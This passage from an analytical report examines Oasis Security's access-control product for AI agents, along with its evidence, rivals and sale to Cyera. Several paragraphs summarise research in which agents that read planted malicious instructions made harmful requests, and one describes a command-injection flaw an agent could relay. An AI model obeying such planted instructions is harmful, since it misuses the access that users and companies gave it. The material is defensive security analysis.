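The two results for Progent disagree about whether it interferes with legitimate work. Suresh and Gao found that its generated rules often allowed only the inputs the model had anticipated, so the agent could not use others that the task turned out to need. They had an interest in their own system looking better, but AAM could plausibly fail the same way, because a model that interprets a request too narrowly will leave the agent without access it needs. *Bounded Agents* (2026) reports another run of Progent, with handwritten rules and a different model. No attack succeeded, and under attack the agent completed about 60% of banking tasks and 88% of office tasks.

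Handwritten rules avoid the misreading, but *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) calls writing them error-prone. Suresh and Gao also had the advantage of seeing the benchmark's task descriptions when they wrote their rules, whereas a company's security team has to write rules before it sees the prompts. Suresh and Gao ran each condition once and have not yet tested AGENTCAP against attackers who adapt to it.

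Hagverdiyev (2026) separated the model's choice from the credential's effect in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*. The experiment recorded what an agent tried to do after reading a malicious instruction, then replayed the same request with a broad credential and with narrow ones. It used 128 scenarios and five small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Depending on the model, between 8.9% and 37.8% of the requests did harm with the broad credential, and none did with the narrow ones.

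That zero is close to guaranteed, because Hagverdiyev specified in advance which actions each task allowed and the service refused the rest. It supports AAM's third step, the narrow identity, assuming the first two steps have set the right limits. The main experiment did not measure whether the agents finished their tasks correctly. In a small extension using six AgentDojo tasks, the models under attack completed the task in 5 of 24 runs with the broad credential and 6 of 24 with the narrow one. These are too few runs to show whether narrow credentials affect useful work.

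The recipients' addresses in Rodriguez's request come from Salesforce, so AGENTCAP's approach of checking their origin would work only if the company trusted the address field and distrusted the comments beside it. Oasis's example does not address this difficulty. AGENTCAP can also forbid an agent to hold certain permissions together, and its analysis tool searches for agents that can both read sensitive data and send messages outside the company. The marketing task needs both permissions, so a company could not ban the combination without stopping the work and would have to rely on the limit on recipients.

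Checking requests one at a time can also miss a series of permitted requests that together do something nobody would have approved. For example, an agent might copy the whole customer list one campaign at a time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, lists limiting the cumulative effect of requests among the main unsolved problems. AAM's log would help someone notice the pattern, but each of Oasis's sample rules applies to a single request.

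### Public tests and changes since the launch

No public test of AAM seems to exist. The product page quotes one customer, an unnamed chief information security officer at a Fortune 500 company, who praises its visibility and control but gives no figures. The Hacker News' *Oasis Security · Dynamic, Intent-Driven Infrastructure Access Control* (2026), an entry for an award that Oasis won, lists the product's features but no results. An Oasis Security brochure reports customer results, but they concern exposed credentials, an expired secret and audits, which its older software handles.

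A useful test would give AAM a large set of prompts and count how often its record matched what the user meant, how many legitimate requests it refused, and how many planted instructions got past it. Oasis could publish these figures without revealing anything about a customer.

Oasis has announced few specific additions to AAM in 2026. It raised $120 million in March, partly to extend its products to more AI frameworks, according to SecurityWeek's *Oasis Security Raises $120 Million for Agentic Access Management*. Its current home page, Oasis Security's *Agentic Access Management*, lists ChatGPT, Copilot, GitHub and BigQuery among the services Oasis covers, but doesn't distinguish what AAM controls from what the older software monitors. The largest planned change is the combination with Cyera's data security software that Alspach described. If it goes ahead, AAM's rules could perhaps depend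 on how sensitive the requested records are, as well as which system holds them.

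## The evidence for the need, the competition and the sale to Cyera

To show that companies need a product like AAM, Oasis has pointed to a survey, figures from its own customers and four security incidents.

### The Cloud Security Alliance survey

The Cloud Security Alliance surveyed 383 IT and security professionals online in August and September 2025. Oasis paid for the survey and wrote the questions with the alliance, which analysed the answers. According to *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities*, 78% of organisations had no documented and formally adopted policy for creating or removing AI identities, and 92% of respondents were not confident that their older IAM tools could manage the risks of AI and NHIs. When a credential might have leaked, 24% of organisations took more than a day to rotate or revoke it.

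The last figure is the most useful because it describes what companies do. A thief can use a leaked key until someone revokes it, so a day's delay is dangerous whether the key belongs to an agent or a backup script.

The confidence figures are weaker than they look, because the 79% in the headline combines people with low and moderate confidence. The 92% was probably calculated similarly. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The State of Non-Human Identity and AI Security* (2026) reports that 12% of organisations were highly confident they could prevent attacks through NHIs, and that even fewer were highly confident in their older tools. If that smaller group was 8%, the "not confident" 92% includes everyone who was moderately confident. A second alliance survey, of 228 professionals in January 2026, grouped moderate confidence with high confidence instead. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent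 access?* reports that 57% had "moderate or high" confidence that their agents' access was appropriately limited.

The 78% figure also covers more than agents. Most respondents to the first survey counted service accounts, keys or tokens, and chatbots as AI identities, so many of the missing policies may concern ordinary keys to AI services. The figure would be more informative beside the share of companies that lack such a policy for their other machine accounts, but the alliance's summary and press release do not give that share.

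The alliance disagrees with its sponsor's recent marketing about whether AI creates a new identity problem. It concluded that AI "does not introduce an entirely new identity paradigm" and instead magnifies old problems with ownership, visibility and credentials. That is close to what Dern wrote in June 2025 but differs from Shelef's "new layer" of November. The alliance added that older tools were never designed for autonomous systems working at high speed. But in the press release, Brickman recommended assigning owners, putting policy in writing and automating the lifecycle, all of which a company can do without AAM.

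The second survey has better evidence about agents. It found that 43% of organisations run agents through shared or generic service accounts, and 31% let them act under a person's identity. Both practices make it hard to tell from a log which agent did what, and AAM's separate identities would help with that. When asked which capabilities would most help them use more agents safely, 52% of respondents chose seeing agents' actions in real time, while 32% chose AAM's central feature, short-lived access for each task.

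### The growth figures

When Oasis Security released the AAM Framework, it reported that agent adoption among its Fortune 500 customers had grown 840-fold between July 2024 and July 2025. It gave no starting number, so the growth could have been from 10 agents to 8,400 or from 1,000 to 840,000, which would require very different security plans. Oasis also did not define adoption or say whether it had followed the same customers all year. If it had not, each new customer's agents would have added to the total. Its other figure, a 1,767% rise in the creation of Copilot agents, is about 19-fold, and Oasis did not explain why the two differ so much.

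Oasis predicted from this growth that agents would outnumber employees at large enterprises by the end of 2025, less than two months later. It has not published a count to show whether they did. *Building The Next-Generation AI Security Platform* (Brickman, 2026), by Oasis's chief executive, cites the research firm Gartner, which estimated that the average Fortune 500 company had fewer than 15 agents in 2025 and predicted that it would have more than 150,000 by 2028. Companies of that size have thousands of employees, so on Gartner's count Oasis's forecast was badly wrong. Gartner may have used a stricter definition, since it counted agents in use, while Oasis may have included every assistant an employee ever set up. Gartner's prediction is still a reason to prepare for agents, but it does not support the claim that they had already overrun large companies.

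The figures published with the sale to Cyera are no clearer. Cyera's *One Platform to Secure the Agentic Enterprise* (2026) puts the growth of NHIs in Fortune 500 companies at nearly 500% in six months. Globes' *Cyera acquires Oasis Security for $1b* attributes a figure of 480% over the same period to Oasis, but for "use of AI" rather than NHIs. Cyera also wrote in July 2026 that NHIs would "soon" outnumber people, although Brickman had said eight months earlier that they already did.

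### The four incidents

When Oasis launched the framework, it cited four incidents to show that the danger was real, but none of them involved an agent deciding to misuse its access.

The first was LLMjacking, in which criminals steal access to language models and leave the victim with the bill. In 2024 the cloud security company Sysdig described a case in which attackers took cloud credentials from a system running a vulnerable version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. A script then checked which of ten AI services stolen credentials could access, apparently so that the attackers could sell the access. Oasis wrote that stolen keys "drove five-figure daily spend", but Sysdig's figure of $46,000 a day was a worst-case calculation that assumed an attacker would run Anthropic's Claude 2 model at the maximum permitted rate, day and night, in four cloud regions. At 500,000 tokens (pieces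 of text) a minute and an average of $0.016 per thousand, each region would cost $8 a minute, or $11,520 a day. The threat is real, and Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* reported that attacks had increased, most often starting with stolen credentials. But the thieves in these cases are people stealing access to AI models.

The second came from Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In May 2024 it disclosed unauthorised access to Spaces, its service for running AI applications, as BTW Media recounts. Oasis referred to "stolen auth tokens", but according to SC Media's *AI firm Hugging Face discloses leak of secrets on its Spaces platform*, Hugging Face had said only that an outsider might have accessed some of the secrets stored there, and it revoked the tokens among them.

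The third was the exposure of up to 64 million job applicants' records at McDonald's, which Oasis called "proof that AI access paths" can damage privacy on a large scale. Paradox.ai ran the hiring site, where a chatbot named Olivia screened applicants. Krebs on Security (2025) reported that two outside researchers, Ian Carroll and Sam Curry, got in because of a weak password. According to Claremont Graduate University's *IDOR Case Study* (2025), the password was "123456", on a test account abandoned since 2019. CSO Online's *McDonald’s AI hiring tool’s password ‘123456’ exposed data of 64M applicants* (2025) describes a second flaw, an insecure direct object reference, which lets a user retrieve any record by requesting it because the server doesn't check whether that user may see it. Olivia had collected the data but played no part in exposing it. Closing unused accounts, as Oasis's framework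 recommends, would have blocked the researchers' way in. Okta (2025) had also stretched the case, using it six weeks before Oasis to illustrate the danger of badly managed agents.

The fourth comes closest to supporting Oasis's argument. A flaw in a program connecting AI agents to the design tool Figma allowed command injection, in which an attacker hides a command inside ordinary input and the program runs it. An agent that had read a malicious document could pass such input along, so the agent's choices might matter. But Oasis cited only the discovery of the flaw, not an attack that used it, and the main remedy is to repair the program.

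These incidents are good reasons to protect credentials and fix software, but they are poor evidence for controls based on an agent's intent. The Cloud Security Alliance has since announced a study, headlined "More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations", that deals much more directly with the risk those controls address.

### Tom Spring's criticism

*The Identity Industry Found a Better Customer*, a June 2026 essay by the security journalist Tom Spring in Security Point Break, is mostly an attack on the market, but it gives a stronger example. Attackers stole the OAuth tokens that Drift, a sales chatbot, used to reach Salesforce. In about ten days in August 2025, they exported data from more than 700 organisations, including several security companies. This too was the work of thieves, but the chatbot's broad standing access made the theft so damaging. Narrow, short-lived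 credentials would have left them much less to take. AAM could have supplied such credentials only if Drift had requested its access through AAM, which an outside supplier might not agree to do.

Spring complained that vendors had rushed from people's passwords to machines and then to agents because investors' money was there. In many cases, he wrote, they were selling "the product you bought in 2019 with a new noun on the brochure". He wrote this after naming Saviynt, AppViewX and Token Security, and mentioned Oasis only as an example of how much money was flowing in. Oasis was founded in 2022, so the charge cannot literally apply to it, but a milder version does because Oasis first offered its existing NHI software as the answer to agents. AAM is more than a new label, because the older software did not interpret an agent's request and create an identity for that one task.

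The industry's statistics also vary widely. One 2026 report gave a figure of 80 machine accounts for every person, while speakers at a European conference put it at 25 to 50. The sources may have counted different things, but a buyer can't tell whether they did.

He accepted that the breaches are real and that companies have too many unmanaged accounts. His main evidence was Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, in which attackers got in with stolen credentials in 13% of breaches, down from 22% a year earlier, but stolen credentials appeared somewhere in 39%. Spring concluded that the credentials attackers now use belong to machines. The Drift theft fits that conclusion, but the percentages he quoted do not separate machines' credentials from people's.

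### Whether Oasis was first

When Oasis Security launched AAM in November 2025, it claimed that AAM was the first identity product built specifically to govern agents from creation to retirement. Microsoft had released a public preview of Entra Agent ID, its identity system for agents, six months earlier. In *Announcing Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Simons (2025) described a first version that did little more than list the agents a company had made with two Microsoft tools. Some users replied that their agents were missing from the list. Simons promised that just-in-time tokens and controls "from creation through decommissioning" would follow.

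Okta announced Okta for AI Agents in September 2025 and also promised to cover the whole lifecycle. Okta scheduled early access for January 2026, and TechIntelPro's *Okta announces new blueprint for the secure agentic enterprise* gave 30 April as the date for general release. A separate Okta product, Auth0 for AI Agents, lets developers build sign-in, approvals and access limits into their own agents. Okta scheduled it for general release in October 2025, a month before AAM.

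Oasis was therefore not the first company to offer an identity product built for agents. It may have been the first to cover the entire lifecycle, because Microsoft had started with a list and Okta's broader product had not shipped. That depends on how much of AAM was available to customers in November, which is unclear from the press release.

By March 2026 Oasis was making a narrower claim. In its funding announcement on Newswire.com, it said it had introduced the first "enterprise-grade, intent-based, just-in-time access" for agents and machines. This is easier to defend because Okta does not plan to add intent-based authorisation until 2027, according to *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions* (Anthony, 2026). Oasis's announcement also called AAM the only platform that governs access before an agent's first action, a claim that was out of date within months.

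### Two rival products

Okta and 1Password, which is best known for its password manager, announced competing products in July 2026. Okta (2026) described Agent Gateway, which, like AAM, sits between agents and the systems they use. 1Password (2026) launched Privileged Access, built on technology from Apono, which had joined 1Password in June.

| | Oasis AAM | Okta Agent Gateway | 1Password Privileged Access |
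|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what it controls | AI agents | AI agents that can connect to an outside MCP server | Employees, service accounts and AI agents |
| Basis for the decision | An interpretation of the request's intent, checked against rules | The identities of the agent and its user, checked against rules | The risk of the request: rules approve low-risk ones, and people review the others |
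| Access it supplies | A temporary identity for one task | A short-lived credential, with the target system's own credentials kept out of the agent's reach | A temporary account or permission, created in the target system |
| Stage in July 2026 | Launched in November 2025 | Research release, on request | Launched |

All three products replace lasting permissions with temporary ones and keep a log. They differ mainly in how they decide what an agent needs. Okta's gateway relies on facts it can verify (which agent is calling and for whom), so it avoids the risk of a language model misreading a prompt. But identity alone does not show which task the agent is doing. If a marketing agent may read leads in Salesforce, the gateway would need another rule to limit it to the campaign its user had in mind. AAM tries to infer that limit from the request.

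Okta evidently thinks Oasis's idea is worth pursuing. Ric Smith, Okta's president of products and technology, told Anthony that a security system has to see both the conversation going into a model and the actions the model proposes. Smith called the work a hard problem. Researchers have not yet settled how tightly to limit an agent without blocking legitimate tasks, and since 2025 Oasis has sold a product that depends on an answer to that question.

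Okta is ahead on delegation. Its Agent-to-Agent Connections, already on general release in July, let a company specify which agents may call which others. The token records the whole delegation chain back to whoever started it. These features are close to the delegation rules that the Coalition for Secure AI proposed and Oasis left out.

1Password treats agents as a new case of an old problem, which is closer to the Cloud Security Alliance's view than to Oasis's. According to its announcement, employees and service accounts build up lasting access through daily work, and agents make this worse. Nancy Wang, its chief technology officer, said in *1Password ties AI agent access to individual tasks* (Anthony, 2026) that an agent is "probably both" human and machine. A company that wants one system for its engineers and agents may prefer this approach, although the launch focused on cloud systems,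 databases and developers' tools, which would not help Oasis's marketing employee much.

Neither rival's announcement includes test results, so a buyer cannot compare the three on how many harmful requests they stop or how much useful work they block. In *Oasis Aims For Partner Push To Enable 'Next Wave' Of Identity Security* (Alspach, 2026), James Hauswirth of the security services firm Cyderes called Oasis "very clearly the front-runner in NHI" and said it could show within hours what used to take months to collect. Hauswirth had done that work by hand, so his comparison deserves some weight. But it concerns finding accounts, the older part of Oasis's business, and Oasis makes most of its sales through firms like Cyderes.

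### The funding and the sale

Oasis raised $120 million on 19 March 2026 in a round led by Craft Ventures, bringing its total funding to $195 million. It reported that new annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of newly sold subscriptions, had grown fivefold in a year, and that most of its customers were Fortune 500 companies. It did not publish the revenue itself or report AAM separately from its older software. The figures suggest that large companies want help with machine accounts, but they do not show how many bought AAM.

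Cyera announced on 28 July that it would buy Oasis. The two companies had signed a letter of intent, but Globes reported that the deal was still subject to a binding agreement. Cyera confirmed the $1 billion price to Alspach, but reports conflict on how much of it is in cash. Globes' *Cyera in advanced talks to buy Oasis Security for $1b* (2026), published three weeks earlier, reported that 30% would be in cash and the rest in Cyera shares. CTech's *Cyber unicorn Cyera acquires Oasis Security in $1 billion deal* put the cash at around $700 million, or about 70%. CTech's figure is more recent, but it is an estimate.

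The $1 billion price is about five times what Oasis had raised. Spring reported that the security company CrowdStrike paid $627.9 million for SGNL, another startup in the same market. The valuation of Oasis was not fully independent, because Sequoia, Accel and Cyberstarts had invested in both Cyera and Oasis. Cyera also paid partly in its own shares, and it is a private company that investors had valued at $12 billion the month before.

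Brickman said he sold because Oasis could see only half of each request. Its software could identify the agent and the system it was trying to reach, but relied on partners' tools to tell how sensitive the data was. Cyera, whose software finds and classifies a company's data, said that knowing where sensitive data is does not help much without control over who or what can reach it. Combining the two makes technical sense, because a rule that allows an agent to read a customer database is safer if the software can also identify which columns hold bank details.

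Lagonsin (2026), in *Cyera completes USD $1 billion Oasis Security deal*, reported the sale's completion on 8 September, six weeks after the announcement. Oasis's platform now operates as Cyera Identity, with Zimerman as the unit's chief technology officer. In its completion notice, Cyera said that trust in an agent should be "evaluated fresh before every action". This is stricter than AAM's launch design, which creates one identity for a whole task. Cyera gave no date for meeting the stricter standard.
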